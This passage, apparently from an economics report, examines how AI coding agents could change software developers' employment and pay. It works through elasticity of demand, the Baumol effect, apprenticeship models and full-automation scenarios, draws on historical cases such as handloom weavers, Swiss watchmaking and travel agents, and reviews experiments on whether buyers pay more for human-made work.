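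Doubling may also be too high an estimate. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who adopted successive generations of coding tools made about 30% more releases, although they wrote many times more code. If each developer also produced 30% more finished software and prices fell in proportion, the industry would need 12% fewer developers at an elasticity of 0.5 and 14% more at 1.5.

Whether jobs grow or shrink therefore depends on an elasticity that nobody seems to have estimated reliably for software. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Demirer and colleagues, who tracked new programs in Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces,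 and a larger share of them find almost no users. Demand may be nearly saturated, since people have limited time to spend on their phones. The new apps may instead be poor, or users may need time to discover good ones, and Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish between these last two explanations. The data also cover ratings and downloads rather than sales, and leave out software that companies buy from each other or build for themselves.

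The longer history of computing is not much more help. The price of computation fell close to zero while computers spread from a few expensive mainframes to almost every workplace. Yet business investment in computer equipment and software peaked at around 4% of GDP, according to AI Frontiers. Spending grew from almost nothing while prices collapsed, which suggests that demand was elastic for a long time. However, the figure combines hardware with software, and rising incomes may explain some of the growth.

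The elasticity probably also differs between kinds of software. A company needs one payroll system and would not buy a second at half the price, but it may have hundreds of chores that staff do in spreadsheets because a custom program would have cost too much. Demand can also become less elastic as a market fills up, as it did for cotton cloth, so a boom in programming jobs over the next few years would not guarantee one in the following decade.

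### The Baumol effect

When machines make some things much more cheaply, the things they don't help with become more expensive by comparison. Economists call this the Baumol effect or Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts an hour, a barber gives two haircuts an hour, and both earn the same because people can change trades. A haircut costs as much as five shirts. If new machines let the factory worker make 20 shirts an hour and her pay doubles, barbershops have to double their pay too or lose their barbers. A haircut then costs as much as ten shirts, although barbers work as before.

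The barber's pay now buys twice as many shirts, but only because other employers would pay him more, and he earns no more than the factory worker. The effect therefore raises pay only if other employers still compete for the same workers and customers keep buying the more expensive service. For the people who do the remaining work to see their pay rise relative to everyone else's, it must also be true that few of the workers displaced by machines can do that work.

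AI Frontiers uses the effect to argue that workers may do well out of automation. Between 80% and 90% of American workers were in agriculture in the 18th century and fewer than 2% are now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher and labour still receives about two thirds of national income. Spending moved to work that machines improved less, such as restaurant meals, on which Americans spend several times as much as on computers. By this reasoning, if AI could write code at almost no cost, its share of income would be very small and workers' share would rise. This argument is about workers in general, and developers might have to change occupations to benefit, as most of the farmers' descendants did.

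A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the third condition. Suppose 100 developers spend 80% of their time coding and 20% deciding what to build and checking it. Agents then take over the coding at no cost. Hourly pay stays the same, so the price of a feature falls by 80%, and customers buy three times as many. Deciding and checking now takes the full-time work of 60 developers, up from 20.

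If all 100 developers can do that work, 40 are surplus, and if none of them leaves, pay falls by about half. If only 30 can do it well, firms bid against each other for them, and their pay settles at about 2.8 times its old level, assuming that demand responds to price at the same rate throughout. The other 70 lose their jobs, and total wages fall by 17%. Customers value good judgment equally in both cases, and only the number of developers who have it differs.

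The optimistic argument also depends on AI being much cheaper than people. According to AI Frontiers, machines only slightly better than workers can take their jobs without lowering prices much, so customers gain little and spend little more on other things. An agent whose running costs were close to a developer's salary would have this effect.

### Who pays to train the next senior developers

In these examples the number of people with good judgment is fixed. Over a longer period it depends on training, which someone has to pay for. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano draws on the economist Gary Becker's argument that a firm has little reason to teach skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she has learned them. Firms get round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's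 contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which pays for her training before she can leave. AI can now do much of this work.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models an apprenticeship in which the trainee works in exchange for training, because she has no money and nobody can hold her to a promise to pay later. AI does simple tasks almost for free, so a beginner has less to offer, but it also makes a well-trained person more productive, so training is worth more. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Luis Rayo calls these two effects the floor and the ceiling of an apprenticeship and says the outcome depends on which rises faster.

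Their expertise leverage ratio measures the gap by dividing the output of a fully trained person by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above Euler's number (about 2.72), the career is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, seniors have less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make the whole career collapse.

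A simple calculation shows where e can come from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time to earn what her skills are worth. To keep her, the senior has to teach her fast enough that staying is always worth as much as leaving, so her output must grow at their shared discount rate, *r*. Longer training gives the senior more years of free labour, but the trainee starts at a lower level and produces less each year. If training lasts *T* years, the senior's profit is proportional to *T* × e^(−*rT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*r*. The trainee's output grows by a factor of e over that period. At a discount rate of 20% a year, the most profitable length for the senior is five years.

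AI limits how low the starting level can be, because nobody will pay for work that an agent does equally well. Suppose an agent alone produces work worth $100,000 a year, and a fully trained engineer using AI produces $400,000. The ratio is 4, and the five-year training is still possible. If agents improve until they produce $300,000 alone and the engineer produces $450,000, the ratio falls to 1.5. Training then lasts only about two years and the senior gets less out of it, so the firm has less reason to train another engineer, even though a trained one produces more.

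Software differs from this model in that junior developers have earned good salaries, so in principle their pay could fall a long way to keep them worth hiring. If firms cut junior jobs without lowering starting pay, either they are reluctant to offer less or juniors' work has lost more value than a lower salary could make up for.

#### When juniors learn from worse teachers

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide finds that automation can slow learning even if every novice still has a job. People in the model are novices for one period and experts for the next. Each expert runs a project that needs several routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks and novices do the rest. A novice becomes as skilled as the expert she worked for. Because the best experts each train more than one novice, their methods spread, and output grows from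 one generation to the next.

When machines take over more routine tasks, each of the best experts needs fewer novices. The displaced novices find work with less skilled experts who previously could not afford help. Output rises at once, because machines do the tasks better and more experts are producing. But some novices now learn from worse teachers and later become worse teachers themselves.

In Ide's illustrative example, the damage from automation takes generations to appear. Each expert hires an average of 1.7 novices before automation and 1.2 after it. Output immediately jumps by 68%, but growth per generation then slows from about 30% to under 10%. By the third generation, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines. If a generation lasts ten years, as the example's discount rate suggests, the gain takes 30 years to disappear.

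The best experts do not take future growth into account because novices cannot pay them for it. A novice can offer to work for nothing but can't borrow to offer more, since no bank would lend against skills it cannot seize. So the experts automate positions that are worth more to the next generation than the machines save today. However, if AI saves experts enough supervision time, they can run more projects and take on more novices, and learning speeds up. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but adds that there are no data yet on where the affected juniors go. So far there are only anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

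#### From fewer juniors to higher senior pay

The effect on senior pay has to be inferred. Suppose an occupation has 300,000 developers spread evenly over 30-year careers, so 10,000 enter and 10,000 retire each year, and developers count as experienced after five years. Suppose firms then permanently halve their entry-level hiring but keep spending the same total amount on experienced developers.

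| Years after the cut | All developers | Experienced developers | Pay of experienced developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 250,000 | no change |
| 5 | 275,000 | 250,000 | no change |
| 15 | 225,000 | 200,000 | +25% |
| 30 | 150,000 | 125,000 | +100% |

Experienced developers gain nothing for the first five years, because the missing juniors would not yet have been competing with them. The later rise in pay goes to people already in the occupation and the few who got in. By the end, their pay has doubled and the occupation is half its original size.

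The assumption about spending is the weak part. Agents have 15 years to learn the work of experienced developers, and if employers' spending on those developers falls by a fifth in that time, the first rise in pay disappears. High pay would also persuade firms to train people again, although a firm that starts training in year 15 gets its first experienced developer in year 20. In the meantime, Becker's problem would remain, because each firm would prefer to hire someone another firm has trained.

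Most proposed remedies change who pays for training. Kellogg Insight mentions trainees who accept lower pay after their training, government grants or loans, and universities that teach graduates enough to be worth more than AI on their first day at work. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a study of software engineers, recommends that firms deliberately design training for juniors, including small tasks meant partly to teach. It compares software work with nuclear power, where US regulators require licensed operators to practise emergencies in simulators because automated plants rarely give them the chance. The law makes power companies pay for that practice, whereas a software firm can leave its competitors to pay for training.

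### When machines can do all of the work

In all these models, people keep some tasks. Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, instead asks what happens to wages if AI can eventually do every kind of economically valuable work. Each kind of work then requires a certain amount of computing power, such as the number of computations needed to match an hour of an engineer's time. In the model, computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end.

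Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, and if the amount of it stays fixed while everything else expands, its price rises without limit. Possible examples are producing energy, running logistics and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it, and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

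The argument starts from the limited number of people. If only they could do some bottleneck work, it would hold back the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until firms found it cheaper to use computing power. So machines eventually do all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. An hour of a person's work is then worth the computing power it saves. If matching an hour of a senior developer's work costs $90 in computing power, no employer will pay her more than $90 for that hour, however much the product earns. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the computing power needed to match their work, since firms would otherwise automate it too.

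Restrepo describes the change as one from multiplying to adding. In the O-ring model, better machines multiply the value of the human task. Once machines can do every bottleneck task, a worker in effect adds a little computing power, and more machines no longer raise the value of her work. Output keeps growing with computing power, while wages level off. If human work is worth 50 units and machines' output grows from 50 to 950, labour's share of income falls from half to 5%, even though wages don't fall.

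Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before this kind of AI. They could set up a zone without it and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market employers have to pay them at least that much in total. Pay in a particular occupation, such as software development, can still fall while the total rises.

#### The path to that point

Pay can change in very different ways as automation proceeds, depending on what limits automation. If firms know how to automate a task but computing power is too expensive, workers move out of the automated tasks gradually, and their pay may dip for a while but does not jump. If computing power is plentiful but firms don't know how to automate the remaining tasks, automation happens in bursts. People whose tasks AI still cannot do may earn a large premium, which disappears suddenly when someone finds out how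 to automate the last of those tasks.

In this second case, a software engineer's pay would rise for years because her skill was scarce, and it would show no sign that it was about to fall. The scarcity argument can therefore be right for a time in Restrepo's model, but scarcity cannot keep raising wages once machines can do all the bottleneck work.

#### Disputed assumptions

The most contested premise is that enough computing power can replace any human work. Restrepo considers the objection that a therapist's human touch cannot be copied, and replies that patients would probably accept a superhuman team that was available at any hour and knew them perfectly. Making up for the missing human would take more computing power, which would only raise the cost. People who, like Imas, think a relational sector will last can answer that buyers may value the person for being a person, which no amount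 of computing changes. That objection matters more to nurses than to most developers, who seldom meet their customers. AI Frontiers doubts that full automation is close, partly because it would also need machines that excel at all physical work.

A second assumption is that computing power will grow without end. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and might reach 10^54 in the long run. But chips and electricity are expensive, and if growth slowed for decades, people could keep doing much of the bottleneck work.

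Restrepo concedes that the guarantee about total wages fails if other things, such as land or energy, are also scarce, because the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy.

The ceiling on wages also stays level only because the computing power needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. If better algorithms kept cutting that amount faster than the value of computing power rose, the ceiling would keep falling.

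*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models a different pattern as the economy approaches full automation. The paper is mainly about when automation can fund its own expansion without workers' savings, but its model also separates the number of jobs from pay per job. A job stays with a person as long as at least one of its tasks needs a human. In the simplest case, further automation cuts total labour income and the number of human jobs in the same proportion, so average pay per remaining job doesn't change. If AI also makes people better at the tasks they keep, average pay rises. For example, if automation removes 40% of both jobs and labour income, and AI then raises the income from each remaining job by 20%, total labour income falls by 28% overall. Pay per job can keep growing because some tasks still need a person, and Restrepo's premise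 excludes such tasks.

### Facts that would favour each model

Data on total software spending would be the most direct test of whether demand is elastic. When the price falls, spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1, so a researcher would need a good price index and sales figures but no count of programs. Data on custom and internal software matter most, because the app stores don't cover it. If spending rose while employment of developers fell, that would suggest the money was going to computing power, sales or profits.

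The Baumol effect would raise the share of project budgets spent on design and review and lower the share spent on writing code. If reviewers' pay also rises faster than other professional pay, few former coders can do the reviewing, but if only the budgets shift, plenty can.

In the apprenticeship models, junior hiring falls first, and any rise in senior pay comes years later. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found something like the first stage in large firms that adopted GitHub Copilot. Hiring fell for juniors in the jobs with the most coding, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady. They explain that AI can raise hiring by expanding software production, lower it by saving labour, and shift tasks between roles, and that their estimates capture only the net effect. The net fall suggests that extra demand did not make up for the saved labour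 at these firms, at least in the first year. It does not show that the training bargain has broken down, since firms may have needed less code from people. Shorter training and lower starting pay would be better evidence for Garicano and Rayo's model. Testing Ide's model would require data on which firms and mentors juniors end up with, as well as how many have jobs.

A fall in the number of jobs while average pay holds steady or rises would fit Edhan and Hellman's model. Cuts in junior hiring would produce the same pattern, because a larger share of the remaining workers would be senior and better paid. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need pay records that follow the same people from year to year.

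Restrepo's model would gain support if experienced developers' pay began to follow the cost of running agents instead of the revenue the developers bring in. Pay would then rise when chips were in short supply and fall when computing got cheaper. A sudden drop in pay for one speciality, soon after agents learned to do the last part of its work, would also support the model. High pay today for work that agents cannot yet do is not evidence against the model, which allows large temporary premiums for such work.

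## Historical cases of crafts that were mechanised

Several trades have already gone through changes like those in the models, and their records are long enough to show what eventually happened to jobs and pay. Handloom weavers are the most famous case, and their history most closely matches the claim that cheap machine output raises the value of the remaining human step.

### Handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that successive machines cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780 and 300 hours around 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but people still wove it by hand, mostly in their own cottages, so weaving became the bottleneck.

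Weavers' pay rose as the O-ring model would predict. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2017) estimates that a weaver around 1770 earned about 70% as much as a building labourer. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have at that ratio. Allen calls the extra pay a rent on a skill that had become scarce.

The table combines Allen's figures for weavers and cloth with weekly pay from a series the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910. Pay is in old pence (240 to the pound).

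| Year | Handloom weavers | Share of cotton cloth woven by power looms | Weekly pay of handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | no figure |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% | 240d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% | 99d |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% | 75d (1830) |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% | no figure |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 100% | no figure |

Between 1806 and 1820 the number of weavers rose by 30%, but their weekly pay fell by 59%, so their total wages fell from about £184,000 a week to £99,000. The trade would have seemed to be doing well in 1820 to anyone who looked only at the number of jobs.

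#### What caused the collapse in pay

Most of the fall in British weavers' wages had happened by 1820, when power looms wove about 10% of cotton cloth, up from about 1% in 1812. These dates don't fit well with the usual explanation, given in MIT Stone Center (2026), that wages collapsed because the power loom spread through Britain between 1800 and 1820.

An older explanation for the weavers' distress is that there were too many of them. In *The Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian William Cunningham wrote that machinery could not explain the distress behind the weavers' strike of 1813, because the power loom was still at an early stage. He also wrote that high pay had drawn so many people into weaving that farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers. Acemoglu and Johnson, who emphasise the power loom, accept that weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment.

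New entrants seem to have made weavers much less scarce before 1820, and the power loom then probably made recovery impossible. If so, the weavers' boom ended partly because too many people could do the remaining task, as in Autor and Thompson's model.

#### Disputes over the wage series

Historians also disagree about when pay began to fall. Acemoglu and Johnson date the golden age to about 1780 to 1800 and the decline to the years after that. According to Allen, earnings surged in the late 1790s and stayed high for about 20 years, until after the Battle of Waterloo in 1815.

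Part of the difference comes from method. Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so weekly earnings depended on how much each weaver produced, which varied greatly. Allen checks the contemporary estimates by taking the price of a standard cloth, subtracting the cost of yarn and the merchant's costs, and multiplying by the number of cloths a good male weaver could make in a full week. This gives the earnings of a fast, fully employed worker, which may overstate what most weavers took home. Wood's series may understate earnings, because some of the evidence from the period came from weavers who were petitioning Parliament for help and had a reason to exaggerate how little they earned. Weavers also seem to have worked longer hours as piece rates fell, so the fall in weekly pay understates how much worse off they became.

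Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820 on either of the two leading price indices, although the choice of index greatly affects estimates of real wages for Britain as a whole in this period.

#### How high pay encouraged the invention

Allen argues that the weavers' high pay helped to bring about the power loom, and this is his most important argument for software. The first commercially successful model, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good handloom weaver. It could compete because factory owners ran it for longer hours, paid the women who operated it less than handloom weavers earned, and sold the cloth at a price that reflected the weavers' high pay.

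Allen calculates that at the actual price of about 300d a piece, a mill with the latest equipment for preparing yarn broke even when its power looms ran at 33 shuttle passes a minute. If weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, the price would have been 245d and the looms would have needed about 70 passes a minute. Engineers reached that speed only shortly before 1822. If weavers' wages had stayed that low, someone would have had to pay for nearly two more decades of development before earning anything.

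Ulster's linen industry offers a rough test of Allen's theory. Manufacturers there could have used power looms with small changes, but in the 1840s wages were so low that hand weaving was cheaper. After the Famine reduced the supply of labour and wages rose, they began to install power looms. Humphries and Schneider dispute Allen's parallel claim about spinning, arguing that hand spinners' wages were too low to have prompted the invention of spinning machines. Their evidence concerns spinners, so it does not settle the question for weavers.

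If Allen is right, a skill shortage tends to end sooner because the high wages it creates encourage employers to automate the work. For example, an employer who pays $200,000 a year for people to review AI-written code has a strong reason to buy an automatic reviewer, even a mediocre one.

#### Who bore the loss

Hand spinners were the first to lose their work to machines. Schneider, in *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimates that spinning employed up to 20% of women and children in about 1770, before mechanisation. Some became weavers, but the women and girls who lost spinning work in farming villages often found nothing to replace it.

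Pay fell for experienced and new weavers alike, but for years hardly any left the trade. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, they stayed because Lancashire's factories did not hire enough people until the 1820s and preferred women and children, and because many weavers hated the idea of factory discipline. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* describes how weavers in east Lancashire rebelled in April 1826 in the face of mass starvation.

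The number of weavers fell by 74% in the 13 years after 1832. If careers in a trade last 40 years and the workers' ages are evenly spread, hiring nobody for 13 years would shrink it by only about a third. Even allowing for early deaths, many weavers must have left the trade mid-career. By 1860 the craft supported at most 10,000 people, about 4% of its peak.

### Cotton cloth and the limits of demand

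Employment in the British cotton industry kept growing as handloom weaving disappeared. By Wood's count, it rose from 168,000 workers in 1788 to 366,000 in 1820 and 455,000 in 1862, when only 3,000 were handloom weavers. Cotton jobs moved into factories, where weekly pay in 1806 was about half a handloom weaver's. Factory workers' real pay hardly rose between 1820 and 1850.

In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen tried to explain why automation adds jobs to an industry for a long time and then removes them. He used two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries, where jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more before further productivity gains reduced employment. His explanation is that demand was very elastic at first and later became satiated.

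An invented example shows how this can happen without any change in customers' tastes. Suppose 100 households might each buy one bolt of cloth, and each has a highest price it would pay. A bolt takes eight hours of work at first, and machines halve both the hours and the price four times. If the number of buyers goes from 5 to 20, 60, 90 and then 98, the total work goes from 40 hours to 80, 120, 90 and 49. Jobs triple and then fall by more than half, although each improvement halves the hours per bolt. The number of jobs starts to fall when most of the people who want the product already have it.

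In another paper, Bessen calculates that an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802. For the number of weaving jobs to grow, customers had to buy more than 25 times as much American cloth. Part of that increase came from the US population growing about fourteenfold over the century, rather than from elasticity.

In 1902 a weaver ran seven or eight power looms, and Bessen attributes much of the saving in labour to what weavers learned about running them, not to new inventions. Tending looms took skill, but a different skill from weaving by hand, and most of the people who learned it were not the old weavers. Software could plausibly follow the same path, with the industry employing more people who direct machines while those who were best at the old craft benefit little.

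Production jobs in American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to about 16,000 in 2011. An earlier round of automation had created these factory jobs. Foreign competition also took many of them, so satiated demand at home cannot explain the whole decline.

Bessen expects current technologies to expand some industries and shrink others, with workers facing disruptive moves into new occupations either way. He does not conclude that every industry follows the same path on the same schedule. His data show that demand for cloth took more than a century to become saturated, but not how close demand for software is to that point.

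### Swiss watches after quartz

Mechanical watches depend on tiny springs and gears that skilled workers make and adjust. A quartz watch, which keeps time with a battery and a vibrating crystal, is more accurate and far cheaper to make. In the 1970s, cheap quartz watches from Asia took much of the market. The Swiss industry's workforce fell from nearly 90,000 in 1970 to 30,000 in 1988, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Watch industry workforce reaches record high*.

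The industry recovered, but not at first through the old craft. *Swiss watchmaking industry*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, credits mass-market models, especially the Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch, and dates the boom in luxury watches to the 2000s. By then the Swiss had stopped competing on accuracy and were selling expensive mechanical watches as luxury goods. Experiments with buyers can test more directly why people pay more for such things.

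| Year | People employed in the Swiss watch industry |
|---|---|
| 1970 | nearly 90,000 |
| 1988 | 30,000 |
| 2005 | 41,728 |
| 2022 | 60,823 |
| 2025 | 64,807 |

Swiss watch exports were worth about CHF 24.8 billion in 2022, among the highest in the industry's history, with a third fewer workers than in 1970. The industry had 835 fewer workers in 2025 than a year earlier, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss watch industry records first job decline since Covid*, and short-time working prevented a larger fall. It exported 14.6 million watches in 2025, 4.8% fewer than in 2024, according to the Swiss SME Portal's *Watchmaking industry remains under pressure*.

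Watchmaking is the most encouraging of these cases for people who expect a craft premium, but the premium did not bring high pay to most of the workforce. Watches can sell for thousands of francs, yet Swissinfo reports that the industry's median salary in 2016 was CHF 5,000 a month, CHF 1,000 below the median for all Swiss workers. The industry median covers everyone from assembly workers to managers, so the few who can build or repair the most complicated movements may still be well paid. Comparable figures from the 1960s would be needed to tell whether watchmakers' pay rose or fell after quartz watches arrived.

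The employment totals also overstate how many people the mechanical craft supports, because they include workers who make quartz watches and people in offices.

Most of the loss fell on people already in the industry. The workforce shrank by two thirds in 18 years, whereas retirement alone would have cut it by about 45%, even if nobody had joined. The recovery came too late for them. A watchmaker who lost a job at 45 in 1978 was 72 in 2005, when JCK reported the largest workforce in 25 years.

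### Travel agents after online booking

Travel agents searched for flights, compared hotels and issued tickets, using reservation systems that the public could not easily reach. From the late 1990s, websites let travellers do this themselves. The number of American travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000, according to an analysis by Ernie Tedeschi of Stripe Economics cited by Silicon Continent. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures republished by Singulariki show 65,700 agents in 2024 and a projected 67,200 in 2034, so the occupation seems to have stopped shrinking.

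The travel agents who stayed in the business began to charge planning fees, moved towards wealthier customers, and joined networks that can offer upgrades and personal itineraries. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

Garicano's explanation is that the machine took over the weak part of the bundle and left the strong part. This is plausible, but the same earnings figures could also result from agencies mainly letting go of low-paid ticketing clerks. The figures are also weekly, so they are not enough to support Garicano's statement that the remaining agents earn more per hour.

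Even if every dollar of the increase was a real raise, agents' total wages were less than half what they would have been if jobs and pay had kept pace with the rest of the economy. Agents had 40% of the jobs, and their relative pay was up by about 14%.

Online booking was one of several causes. US airlines began to cap the commissions they paid to agents in 1995 and had largely abolished them by 2002. The attacks of September 2001 and the pandemic each cut travel sharply. Websites made it easier for airlines to stop paying agents, so the effects of online booking and the commission cuts are hard to separate.

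It is also less clear who bore the loss, because the totals do not separate agents who lost their jobs from young people who never became agents. If nobody new had joined, retirement would have produced a steady fall of about 60% over 25 years, but the actual fall was uneven.

### What these cases can show about software

People usually choose cases like these because they already know the outcome. Watches and travel agents come up in arguments about AI because something of the craft survived, and weavers because their ruin was so visible. The British Academy's *Stranded spinsters* notes that the standard examples omit hand spinning, an earlier and more significant case, partly because the workers were nearly all women and children working at home. Nobody has drawn a random sample of mechanised crafts and counted how often the survivors did well. The cases therefore show that workers at a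 bottleneck can earn a large premium for 20 years, and that such a premium can disappear while the number of jobs is still rising, but not how likely either outcome is.

These cases are also poor guides to the level of pay. Weaving was quick to learn, whereas developers need years to learn to judge a risky change, so a premium for that skill could last longer, unless AI tools also shorten the training. Few software customers resemble luxury watch buyers. The travel agents' new work, advising clients who want someone to handle a complicated problem, has closer equivalents in consulting and support.

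The speed of mechanisation makes the largest difference to which workers are harmed. English bootmaking mechanised slowly. Between 1851 and 1911, mechanisation removed 152,000 artisan jobs and created 144,000 new ones, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026). Bootmakers already in the trade rarely lost their work, and the craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond, 2024) explains that when firms adopt machines slowly, some demand for the old skill remains, and experienced workers can meet it until they retire.

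AI could spread through software work much faster than power looms spread through weaving. It took about 40 years after Horrocks's patent for power looms to weave nearly all cotton cloth. By Allen's figures, the building, steam engine and machines for even a small mill of 100 looms cost about £4,500, when a weaver in good times earned about £1 a week. A software firm can start using a coding agent in an afternoon, and AI coding tools went from completing lines to carrying out whole assignments in about four years.

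The early signs look more like bootmaking than weaving, because employment has fallen mainly among beginners. Fortune (2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking by 3.8% a year. But bootmakers had 60 years to retire. If agents learn the experienced developers' remaining tasks within ten years, only about a quarter of those developers will have reached retirement by then, and the rest will face the choice that weavers faced in the 1830s.

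## Tests of whether buyers pay more for human-made things

Part of the Swiss watchmaking craft survived because some buyers still wanted mechanical watches after more accurate quartz watches appeared. Experimenters can test for such a craft premium directly by showing people the same object, changing only who they believe made it, and seeing whether the price they will pay changes.

Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer ran four studies for *The Handmade Effect* (2015) in which they described products as handmade or machine-made. People found the "handmade" products more attractive, largely because they felt that such products symbolically contained love. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for the effort, quality and uniqueness that people associate with handwork. However, people preferred handmade gifts for someone they loved but not for a more distant acquaintance. They also paid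 more for a handmade gift meant to express love than for one chosen because it performed best, which is how a company chooses an invoicing system.

Researchers have run many more experiments since AI began to produce pictures and prose. Some hide who made the object and measure how much people like it, some reveal the maker and measure how people react to the label, and a few ask people to pay. Results that seem to conflict often come from experiments that measure different things.

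### What people like when nobody tells them who made it

In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 made with AI, and asked readers which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median reader got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made. Even among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% of those who named a favourite chose an AI-made picture, compared with 60% among those with the highest opinion of it.

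Readers also tended to believe that a person had made the picture they liked best. They judged their own favourite to be human work 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human work 54.6% of the time. The pattern appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human ones. People may enjoy a picture more once they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign of a human maker. Chen and colleagues cannot fully separate these explanations, but in either case people's belief about the maker is often wrong.

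The readers were volunteers from one blog's audience. The human pictures were well regarded and the AI ones were submitted by people who make AI art, so neither set represented typical work. The test therefore compares good examples of each, which is a reasonable way to check whether the best human work has a visible advantage.

Tests in other media give similar results. In a poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one, and they rated the AI poems higher. Listeners prefer AI music until they learn where it came from, according to ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026). In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, the experiment closest to ordinary commercial work, people rated advertising copy and campaign material by ChatGPT-4 higher than work by professional content creators.

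A blind test of software would ask people to use two programs that do the same job. If both behave identically, users have no reason to prefer either one, so any premium for human-written code would have to come from knowing who wrote it.

### What the label changes

Researchers at Columbia Business School took 14 little-known works by Gauguin, Warhol and other artists, and 14 images that AI had generated in similar styles. In a pretest, people generally could not tell the two groups apart, even when they felt sure they could. Participants then valued art labelled as AI-made 62% lower than art labelled as human-made. They estimated what the pictures were worth but did not have to buy any.

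The same research, published as *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023), also found that the bias persisted when an AI had only assisted the artist. However, people gave the artist more credit if they had first seen art made by AI alone. Most professional software is now made with AI assistance, since most developers use AI tools. If customers reacted to code as these participants reacted to pictures, a developer who used an agent for the routine parts would lose much of the benefit of designing the rest herself.

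The penalty applies to creative writing as well as pictures. Open Forum's *Of art and artifice* describes 16 experiments on creative writing that consistently found a penalty when readers learned that AI was involved. In the advertising experiment, revealing the source narrowed the gap in ratings, but the AI's copy still rated higher. Advertising copy serves a practical purpose, so readers may care less about who wrote it than they would with a poem. Most software is similar in this respect.

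### What people pay

In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work, though they did not have to spend any money. The paper links this preference to the value people place on effort.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Partway through, participants rated the story and reported how much of their study payment they would give up, or how much extra work they would do, to read the ending. Those who believed that AI wrote it found it less authentic and less evocative, but they offered as much to finish it as the others did. Yet 40% of participants said that they would pay less for an AI-written work, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025). The study used only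 one story and small sums, and readers who are halfway through a story may want to know how it ends whoever wrote it. Still, it shows that survey answers can overstate the premium for human-made work.

Auctions of pictures have not produced a consistent premium either. Lane, Pickard and Walker sold art prints in a laboratory and reported in 2025 that consumers were indifferent between human and AI production. Small premiums are hard to detect this way. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a larger follow-up, calls for 252 people in each group and £12 for each bidder. If bids vary as much as they did in the laboratory, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 58 pence. A premium of 20 pence on a £3 print would probably go undetected.

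For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned commercial logos, watercolour landscapes and charcoal drawings of animals, then had an image generator produce versions based on them. Participants rated the AI drawings as more creative than the originals and bid more for the AI landscapes.

#### Exclusivity

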